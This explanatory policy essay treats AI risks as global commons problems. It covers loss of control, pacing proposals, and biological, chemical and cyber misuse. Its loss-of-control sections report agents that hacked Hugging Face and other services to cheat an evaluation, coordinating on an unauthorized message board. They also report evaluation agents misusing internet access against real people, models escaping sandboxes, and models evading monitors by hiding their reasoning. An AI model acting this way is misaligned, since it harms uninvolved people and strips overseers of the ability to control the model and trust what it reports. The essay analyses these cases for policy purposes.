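Whose effort lowers the risk depends on the task. Preventing an escape is close to a weakest-link problem, because one careless developer could cause a disaster however careful the others were. Finding a reliable alignment method, meaning a way to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, is a best-shot problem, since one laboratory's success could serve everyone.

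As with formal verification, a safety method protects the world only from systems whose developers use it. In the earlier invented example of five developers, the careless one had a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe and the four careful ones had 1% each. Suppose a laboratory publishes a method that halves the risk for any developer that adopts it. If the developers fail independently, as assumed before, the total risk depends heavily on which developers adopt the method.

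| Who adopts the method | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.5% |
| The four careful developers | 11.8% |
| Only the careless developer | 8.7% |
| All five | 6.9% |

Careful developers are the most likely to adopt the method, but it helps least when they do. If the method made models slower or more expensive, careless developers would have a reason to skip it. Spending money to make a known method cheaper could therefore protect more people than spending it on a slightly better one. But if every developer used the same method, a hidden flaw in it would affect all their systems at once.

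AISI states in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that alignment is not solved and that developers can't yet guarantee their systems will always behave as intended. Until they can, safety depends on each developer noticing bad behavior in its own systems and stopping it in time.

### The evidence at the start of 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by Bengio and colleagues published in February, found early signs of the abilities a system would need to escape control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans, but not at a level that would make escape possible. Models had become more likely to recognize tests and find loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

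Bengio and colleagues reported wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is. They traced this to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and how people will deploy them. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, while others thought it likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences would be so severe.

### The Hugging Face incident

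In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that it had detected an intrusion and suspected an AI agent acting on its own. The following week, OpenAI confirmed that its own system was responsible, ABC News reported. OpenAI had been evaluating a combination of models, including one it had just released and a more capable one still in internal testing. By OpenAI's account, the system had gone to "extreme lengths" for the narrow purpose of obtaining secret information that would let it cheat on the evaluation.

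*OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agent had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI later disclosed that the agent had breached other services besides Hugging Face (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services*).

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor for the safety group Redwood Research then investigated the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes many agents coordinating a hack over several days on an unauthorized shared message board. OpenAI had meant to isolate the roughly 700 agents from one another. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that communicating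 let the agents pursue goals that none could have achieved alone.

AISI, a government tester, reported a similar failure in August. During one of its evaluations of hacking ability, AI agents took sustained action against real people, beyond the limits of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools a real attacker would have, and they misused it in a small number of runs. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls this one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designed the tests. By October it could resume most of its work.

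These events are much better evidence than anything available in February, because they happened outside the laboratory and harmed people who had no part in the tests. They still fall far short of a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path to catastrophe into steps and argue that evidence for one step does not establish the others. The table applies a simplified version of these steps to the public record.

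| Step | Had it happened by early December 2026? |
|---|---|
| An AI system acts against its operators' intentions | Yes, more than once |
| It harms people or organizations outside the test | Yes |
| The damage spreads widely through society | No |
| People try to stop it and fail | No |
| A global catastrophe follows, and recovery fails | No |

The agents were trying to do well on a test, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, found no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. This supports Sienicki and Sienicki's view that a system can do harm without being hostile to anyone. But it is weak evidence that AI systems would try to gain lasting power, which many of the worst scenarios require.

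### Models that are harder to oversee

The incident raised the question of whether developers would catch the next one sooner. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

AISI expected this kind of oversight to weaken. In May 2026 it published a study, based partly on 25 expert interviews, of how people might lose the ability to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterward. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces that study. By December, AISI had also tested frontier models itself. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make systems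 monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

AISI's December account reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. Models have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. AISI concludes that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

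The sandbox result shows what models can do when instructed, so it does not show how often they would try to escape unprompted. But the Hugging Face incident showed that agents sometimes exceed their limits without being told to, and the two findings together are more worrying than either alone.

Sienicki and Sienicki express the general problem as a gap, G = C<sub>AI</sub> − C<sub>control</sub>, between what AI systems can do and people's ability to understand, limit and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. AISI's findings suggest that some forms of control could even decline as capability grows. However, nobody has units for either term, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a widening gap can still leave an adequate margin of safety.

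For a global commons problem, the cause of the decline in visible reasoning matters as much as its size. If reasoning becomes less visible because of general improvements in models, careful developers will lose this safeguard along with careless ones. Failures at different developers would then be more likely to coincide, and all developers would benefit from a new monitoring method.

### Is the danger too uncertain to be a common interest?

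Some people accept that a catastrophic loss of control would hurt every country but deny that countries share an interest in preventing it, because they think the probability is too low or too uncertain to justify sacrifices. Sienicki and Sienicki themselves give no probability of extinction and caution that many of the scenarios depend on abilities that nobody has demonstrated.

The objection that a catastrophe is unlikely differs from the objection that its probability is uncertain. To use invented figures, suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion and has a 0.1% chance of happening over some period. The expected loss is $100 billion, so a measure that halved the chance would be worth $50 billion. If the measure cost $10 billion, the world would gain from it, even if no single country would pay for it alone.

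A low enough probability can make a particular proposal not worth its cost. If the chance is 0.01%, the measure is worth $5 billion but costs $10 billion, so countries have no common interest in paying for it. A measure costing $1 billion would still be worthwhile.

Uncertainty alone does not have this effect. If the chance is equally likely to be 0.2% or practically zero, the average is 0.1%, and the measure is worth the same $50 billion as before. The difficulty is deciding how likely each figure is. A government that is nearly sure the true figure is zero will refuse to contribute, and no one can prove it wrong, while a government that acts on any tiny chance of disaster could justify almost any restriction, even one that delays useful medicines. The objection is therefore more persuasive against expensive measures than against cheap ones. It became somewhat less persuasive in 2026, when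 the first steps toward the danger were no longer hypothetical.

### Do states already have a legal duty to act?

The lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the threat of human extinction, even though scientists don't agree on its probability.

Druzin and colleagues base their argument on the precautionary principle and the right to life. Under the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could lead to irreversible harm. They argue that this has become a general principle of international law and now covers threats to humanity's existence. The right to life, in human rights law, obliges a state to take active steps against threats to life as well as to refrain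 from killing. They conclude that if a state has to take those steps before the threat is certain, it has to regulate the development of dangerous AI.

Druzin and colleagues think existing rules do not fulfill this duty. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" to people, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention was the first binding treaty on AI, but neither directly addresses extinction. Druzin and colleagues also cite a California bill on catastrophic risks from advanced models, which the governor vetoed in September 2024.

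The argument's first step is the most open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle, and a state that rejects it as a general rule can reject the duty built on it. The second step relies on human rights duties, which states owe mainly to people under their own jurisdiction. How far those duties protect people abroad is contested, and in a global commons problem most of the people at risk live abroad. This gap may matter less for loss of control than for other harms, because a state's own population would be in danger too. China has also signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty protecting the right to life, so its duty would have to rest on other law.

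Even a well-established duty would not stop free riding by itself, since no court could force a major power to regulate its AI companies. But a government that left regulation to others would be breaking an obligation, which its own citizens, courts and negotiating partners could hold against it.

### Could a handful of companies prevent it?

Others think the problem needs no global regime because so few companies build frontier AI. They argue that these companies understand their systems best and can act faster than governments can negotiate. The companies have also shown some willingness to hold back. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a training sandbox (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

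Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* publishes figures on the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. For now, AISI favors this general kind of cooperation. It wants to develop technical standards with the industry rather than impose requirements on developers.

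OpenAI says its pause came at "a real competitive cost" and argues that shared rules are necessary so that careful laboratories don't fall behind. Voluntary restraint is hardest to sustain when a competitor refuses to join, and it doesn't bind developers that enter the field later. A company also bears only a small part of the harm it could cause. Both problems would remain even if every current leader were sincere.

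There is also a historical reason for doubt. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, argue that governments should govern AI as they have governed other global risks, including nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Nuclear weapons also had only a handful of makers at first, and governments still wanted treaties and inspections, because having few makers does not ensure that each is careful.

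Companies may also use warnings to protect their position. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advises taking Anthropic's warning seriously, but not using it to justify entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Rules that an independent body can verify would help, since they are harder to skew toward one company's interests.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Because only a few countries can create the risk, an agreement among the main developers and their host governments might prevent most of the danger without 190 countries having to sign it. New developers would need to be able to join, and someone other than the companies would have to check compliance.

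### The proposal to limit AI capability

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed something close to such an agreement among companies in *People must remain in control of the future*. They still consider it imperative to build smarter AI, but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's summary, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

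The proposed measure is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea about a week earlier, in a post that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects major new abilities as log-perplexity, the logarithm of this number, reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning.

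A single numerical limit lets everyone see whether a developer has crossed it, but only if everyone measures it the same way, and Davidmanheim points out that they don't. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss (the log-perplexity added up over the passage) of 140. If one splits the passage into 140 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.7, so the second seems to have reached the limit first. Measuring loss per character on the same text would fix this particular problem.

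Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He agreed that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself repeatedly without human oversight, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss is measured after pretraining, the first stage of training, and does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would give laboratories an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Laboratories could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

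Pretraining measures can miss large gains in capability. According to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A cap on pretraining alone would still allow such gains. Fishery regulators had the same problem when they limited the number of boats and owners built bigger ones.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, analyzed a simple version of the plan, in which developers would not train models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would do good, though less than other ways of slowing development. They also expect that developers could get around it. For example, a laboratory could build an extremely capable model that never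 used the letter Z, which would score badly at predicting ordinary text. They would accept perplexity limits as part of a broader system.

The measurement problems look easier to solve than the political ones. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. If only OpenAI and Anthropic observed a limit, every other developer, including those in China, would be free to overtake them. Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, which would bring in governments able to enforce a limit. OpenAI and Anthropic now publicly agree that some form of pacing is desirable, but neither has yet committed to a numerical limit.

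## Biological, chemical and cyber misuse

In misuse, unlike in loss of control, someone intends the harm and uses AI to cause it. The answers to the five questions therefore depend on who that is (a terrorist group or a government, for example) and how far the weapon's effects spread. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, points out that arms control has dealt mainly with states threatening other states, while AI also brings threats from groups that answer to no state.

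### Terrorists with pathogens or poisons

Lists of AI risks usually group biological and chemical weapons together, as the Strategic Foresight Group does in its four extreme risks, but their effects spread over very different distances. Infected travelers can carry a contagious pathogen from one city to every country, while a poison harms the people near it. The nerve agent sarin, which the Aum Shinrikyo cult released in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, all in that city.

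Chemical terrorism is a weaker example of a shared risk than a pandemic. A country can only partly protect itself against a pandemic, but it can do much more by itself against a chemical attack, such as controlling the sale of dangerous materials, watching known extremists and preparing hospitals. Other countries share the threat of chemical terrorism because a group can carry its methods across a border, but an attack on one country does not injure people in the next.

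Either kind of attack could start almost anywhere. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, part of the Brookings Institution's collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, Chan warns that AI could give untrained people expert help. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors, adds that such tools are most dangerous when laboratories are poorly overseen and materials are easy to get across borders. This makes prevention close to a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful AI developer, supplier or laboratory matters most. Strict rules in one country would also push attackers toward models and suppliers elsewhere, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage".

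No government gains from such an attack unless it sponsors the group. In the payoff table for two states, racing was tempting because it gave a state an advantage g over its rival. A state gains no such advantage by letting terrorists use its country's AI models, so its only temptation is to free ride on other countries' prevention.

### Weapons programs run by governments

A government that builds a biological or chemical weapon wants to threaten particular enemies. Those enemies are the most exposed, and they can partly protect themselves with medical defenses and the threat of retaliation. The harm starts in the state that has the program, and the remedy is for that state to restrain itself. Other countries can't do this for it, so free riding hardly arises, as in a nuclear crisis. The work moving abroad isn't an issue either, because a government controls its own military laboratories.

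Treaties already ban biological and chemical weapons, but suspicion between rivals is the obstacle to enforcing the biological ban. O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings collection, notes that laboratories are smaller and less distinctive than missile bases, and that governments have never agreed on a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. AI would make verification harder if it let a small team do work that once required a large institute.

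Contagious agents are the exception because a state that released one could not keep it away from its own people. Agents can also escape from laboratories by accident. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The outbreak stayed local because anthrax rarely passes from person to person, but an engineered virus might spread more widely. A government's work on contagious weapons therefore puts every country at risk, even if its purpose is to gain an advantage over one of them.

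### How much AI helps with biological weapons

According to the GCSP article, almost no government disputes that a capable model could help a terrorist design a pathogen. The size of that help, which researchers call "uplift", is harder to establish. They usually measure it by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet.

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early OpenAI trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, participants with the model scored higher on average for accuracy, by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

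A later model had a larger effect. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports a trial in which people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63 percent on average, versus 25 percent for those with only the internet. The groups were small, but Anthropic decided it could not rule out that the model would seriously help novices, and released it with stricter safeguards.

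Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet while attempting harmless tasks that together resembled producing a virus. Only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, though the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

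These models had relevant knowledge. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about solving practical problems in virology experiments. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent. But a novice may not know what to ask such a model, or may lack the manual skill to follow a correct answer in the lab.

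The laboratory trial is the best evidence of the four because it measured what people could physically do in a lab. Its results are also the most reassuring. But all four studies used models from mid-2025 or earlier, and models in late 2026 can guide a long project far better. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have training and are nearly capable, who might become capable with AI's help.

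Even modest uplift can matter when the harm is very large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a terrorist pandemic over some period is 1% without AI, and that the pandemic would kill 10 million people. If AI raised the chance to 1.4%, expected deaths would rise from 100,000 to 140,000. The extra 40,000 expected deaths would be spread across the world, including countries where nobody had misused AI.

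### Why cyberattacks are a mixed case

A criminal can attack a computer in any connected country, and organizations everywhere run the same operating systems and rent space from the same cloud providers. But most break-ins harm the organization that the attacker chose and its customers. Countries therefore share the risk of cybercrime mainly through the tools criminals use and flaws in common software. Each country can do much of the defense itself. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) believes that standard good practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen.

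Rivalry between states matters more when governments do the hacking. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a lecture in which Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. He said the agency linked about three-quarters of them to states, and he named Russia, China and Iran. A state that steals secrets gains at its rival's expense, so neither has much reason to help the other defend itself.

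Hacking tools do not always stay with the government that made or used them. In 2017, the WannaCry worm spread to about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals, using an attack method that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost. A few weeks later, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, which used the same method, against Ukraine. It crippled companies around the world and also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. Criminals and state-sponsored groups can also use the same AI hacking tools. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the FBI has warned that both use Artex, one of the programs that let AI agents carry out attacks.

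A government that discovers a flaw in common software faces this mixture of motives. It can keep the flaw secret to spy on rivals, or tell the software's maker, who will repair it for everyone. In a made-up example, secrecy is worth 3 to the government, and its country would lose 10 if someone else found and used the flaw. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected loss is 1, so the government keeps the secret. But if nine other countries use the same software and would each lose as much, the expected loss to all ten is 10, which is more than the government gains, so its choice leaves the world worse off.

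AI may change that choice by helping other people find the same flaw sooner. If the chance that someone else finds it rises to 50%, the government's own expected loss is 5, and reporting the flaw is also in its own interest.

The table applies the five questions to all of these cases.

| Case | Who is exposed? | Can a country protect itself alone? | Where can it start? | Whose effort lowers the risk? | Would activity move abroad? |
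|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists with a contagious pathogen | Every country | Only partly | Wherever there are laboratories and capable models | The least careful developer, supplier or laboratory | Yes |
| Terrorists with a chemical weapon | The country attacked | Largely | Wherever people can get the materials | Mainly the target country, helped by suppliers elsewhere | Yes |
| A government's biological or chemical weapons | Its enemies, or everyone if a contagious agent escapes | Partly | In that state | That government | No |
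| Criminal hackers | Any organization online | Largely | Anywhere | Each defender, plus the makers of software and AI models | Yes |
| Government hackers | Rivals, and others if the tools spread | Partly | In states with hacking programs | The attacking government and each defender | No |

### The rise in attacks in late 2026

At the start of November, the attacks that British officials expected had not yet come. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were using AI to find many more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers' use of those flaws. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

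The attackers combined software built for authorized security testing with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to other companies' models. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that victims suffered anything from outages to full compromise of their systems. The NCSC officials said that none of the weaknesses were new. The tools work faster and more persistently than people and cost little to run. They also make a lot of "noise", which helps defenders notice them, although future tools may be quieter.

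An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike cited an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina to show how little skill the attacker needed. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. According to Johnson, the agent found and used a weakness within 90 minutes.

Japan's figures show a much steeper rise. Companies there must report personal data leaks to the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. Its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorized access") includes a preliminary table for 2026.

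| Month in 2026 | Reports of leaks through unauthorized access |
|---|---|
| April | 166 |
| May | 163 |
| June | 185 |
| July | 212 |
| August | 235 |
| September | 303 |
| October 1–16 | 830 |

Companies filed about 10 leak reports a day in September and 52 a day in early October. The total since April was 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The leaks exposed about 260 million personal records. That is more than twice Japan's population because some people are counted more than once.

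The number of separate attacks probably rose less than the number of reports, because a company and its contractor may both report the same event, and one attack on a cloud provider can produce reports from many of its customers. The regulator's table also doesn't record which attacks involved AI, and Nippon.com reports only that many are thought to have. With the British findings, the figures are good evidence that attacks increased in more than one country at about the same time, but they don't show how much of the increase came from AI.

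Attackers' tools are likely to improve further. On December 1, the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* notes that the testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find. The NCSC advised organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours.

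### One release reaches every country

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, find and close suspicious accounts, and improve its safeguards after release. It loses these controls over an open-weight model. A user with some skill can train a copy further until it stops refusing, and if the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it cannot recall the copies.

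This makes open-weight release a weakest-link problem. If nine developers keep a dangerous ability out of public hands and a tenth releases it, attackers everywhere can use it. If, for illustration, ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of making such a release in a given year, the chance of at least one release would be about 65%. A national ban on open releases would not protect a country from models released elsewhere.

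The best public measurement of the danger is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes. They tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, in July 2026, shortly before its planned open-weight release. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for the best earlier open-weight model and 28.5 for the leading American models, TechInformed reported. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended organizations on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial network access. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

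Criminals buy stolen or resold access to closed models, but the developers can cut off that access once they find it. Open models of this size need a lot of expensive hardware, which keeps some attackers from running their own copies, though they can rent the hardware or use a smaller model. Open models also lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders some time. If a closed model finds a software flaw months before any open model could, the software's maker has a chance to repair it first.

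### The case for open models

Defenders need to find software flaws as much as attackers do. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot argues that open access helps teams check old software that rarely gets a security review. A hospital or a ministry can also run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential data to a foreign company, and no foreign government can cut off its access.

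This matters most in poorer countries. Qi writes that many of them are more exposed to cybercrime and have less capacity to respond. Restrictions on AI could widen that gap, so he wants rules aimed at clearly defined dangerous uses, with help for countries that lack the means to apply them. If only a few companies in rich countries decided who counts as a defender, a hospital in Kenya might wait a long time for access.

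Attackers may still gain more than defenders in the short run. According to Martin, David Chismon, one of the NCSC officials who reported the rise in attacks, expects this because automated defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. Defenders have to close every gap, often on equipment that cannot be switched off, while an attacker needs only one. The situation could improve in the longer run. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears out the brush.

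The case for openness is much weaker for biology than for cybersecurity. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas a vaccine takes months to develop and far longer to reach everyone. Few legitimate users need a model that can help make a dangerous pathogen, but millions of programmers want a model that understands code, and understanding code is most of what hacking requires.

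Developers may also find dangerous biological knowledge easier to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their other abilities and resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. They could still use such information when it was in the prompt, so filtering gives only partial protection. The results still suggest that a developer could publish a useful model that leaves out dangerous knowledge. It is uncertain whether filtering would work as well for models hundreds of times larger.

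### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried something similar for hacking. While training Kimi K3 further to build Kimi K3.1 Pro, it found that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier says nobody at Moonshot had set out to teach this ability. It came from security material in the general training data and security exercises among the training tasks. Before the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both the data and the tasks, and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

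Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts and gave both versions the same test, which asked them to exploit real, recently disclosed flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results, along with Moonshot's score for an open-weight model from its rival DeepSeek.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
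| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them, it would have scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The released model was still far better at hacking than the one that had worried the British and American institutes three months earlier.

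The effect of Moonshot's cuts depends on what other models attackers could download. If the scores are comparable, an attacker who wanted the strongest open-weight model on this test would have chosen DeepSeek's, which scored 85.7%. The cuts kept the best open score at that level rather than letting it rise to 90.5%. Larger cuts would not have added protection unless DeepSeek had made cuts too.

Moonshot's restraint is nevertheless a small example of one firm making sacrifices that protect others. The company gave up part of its model's ability, including for customers who would have used it to defend their own systems, and used computing power on the comparison. Moonshot also had selfish reasons to act. Kimi K3 had drawn scrutiny in August after escaping a test environment, and the US government had accused the company of using banned chips, so Moonshot stood to benefit from a reputation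 for caution.

Moonshot justifies the release on the principle that open models should not push hacking ability beyond what is already available. It says that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If other developers adopted this rule, it would slow the spread of dangerous abilities but not stop it, because open models could follow each advance in closed ones. The rule would also let the companies with the strongest closed models, most of them American, set the pace.

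Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same comparison between versions of a model with and without the dangerous material. That could make cooperation easier for a company in an assurance game, which would hold back if its rivals did, because it could see what they had given up. The figures would be more convincing if an outside body ran the test, because each company can choose a test that suits its own model.

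### Who pays to repair shared software

Once someone repairs a flaw in widely used software, users in every country can install the repair. The repair is therefore a global public good, and finding it is a best-shot problem. AI has made this work much faster. Horne said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had repaired more than a thousand in a month. Linux runs a large share of the world's servers and phones.

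Companies that sell software pay for repairs from their sales revenue, but much essential software is free, and nobody has to pay for its repairs. In 2014, researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypted much of the web's traffic. Some of the world's richest companies depended on OpenSSL, but each had left the cost of maintaining it to the others, and the project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations.

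After Heartbleed, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other large companies agreed to fund OpenSSL and similar projects through the Linux Foundation. In Olson's terms, they were an intermediate group, small enough for each member to notice whether the others paid. Germany has since set up the Sovereign Tech Agency, which uses public money to pay for the upkeep of such software. Most of the benefit goes to people outside Germany, but the government evidently thinks the benefit to Germans is worth the price.

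Installing a repair also costs money, and each organization has to do it for itself. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed and calls for urgent investment. Johnson reports, however, that American policymakers were worried in November about outages that seemed to come partly from the rush to install so many repairs. Waiting is also dangerous, because attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was. An organization that can't afford to install it promptly may end up worse off than before the repair was published. Help with installing repairs could therefore be worth more to poorer countries than another program for finding flaws.

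### Joint action against non-state groups

Chan proposes that the United States and China agree on common guidelines for what models must refuse to help with, share information about people who try to misuse models, and set up emergency channels for attacks by groups that belong to neither state. An emergency channel would help if a terrorist group made an attack on one country look like the work of the other. The two governments agreed on a plan for an incident channel in September 2026, which partly meets Chan's third proposal.

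Common guidelines would cover most of the strongest models, since developers in these two countries make nearly all of them. But rules about what a model must refuse do little for open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals. For those models, the guidelines would have to specify what developers must test and remove before release.

Governments can share information about biological threats more easily than about hacking. Neither government wants a terrorist to have a pathogen, so a warning about one person's attempts gives away little of value. But a warning about hackers may go to the government that employs them. This seriously limits cooperation, since three-quarters of the attacks on Britain's infrastructure are apparently linked to states. The GCSP article suggests a narrower kind of sharing, in which companies everywhere would report certain events within about 72 hours,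 including theft of a model's parameters and failure of its biological safeguards.

The contributors disagree about how much the United States and China can achieve alone. Zheng Lefeng compares the problem with nuclear weapons, where governments could control scarce materials such as enriched uranium and most agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. AI has no equivalent material, and models are cheap to use and easy to copy, so Zheng regards an agreement between the two countries as necessary but far from sufficient, and wants to extend it through the United Nations. Qi thinks cooperation should start with small, specific steps, such as parallel safeguards on chemical and biological outputs, which build trust without requiring either side to reveal much.

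Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that the two countries don't need matching laws to begin cooperating. According to ITIF's summary, he proposes joint research, incident reporting and shared testing by people acting as attackers. The testing must be designed carefully, because a list of successful attacks on a model's safeguards would be useful to real attackers and to each country's own hackers.

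Some of the most practical measures have little to do with AI models. O'Hanlon favors screening people who want to use advanced equipment for making DNA. A terrorist with complete instructions still has to obtain the materials, so screening would work even against someone using an open-weight model with no safeguards. Screening is also a weakest-link measure, because a buyer rejected by one supplier can try another in a country that doesn't check. Helping that country screen buyers would protect every other country, including the one that funds the help.

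## Disputed candidates: information, finance, the environment and concentrated power

The lists of proposed shared risks differ most on slower harms, such as damage to information, finance, the environment and the distribution of power. They differ partly because each category covers harms that spread in different ways. The table splits the four candidates into seven cases.

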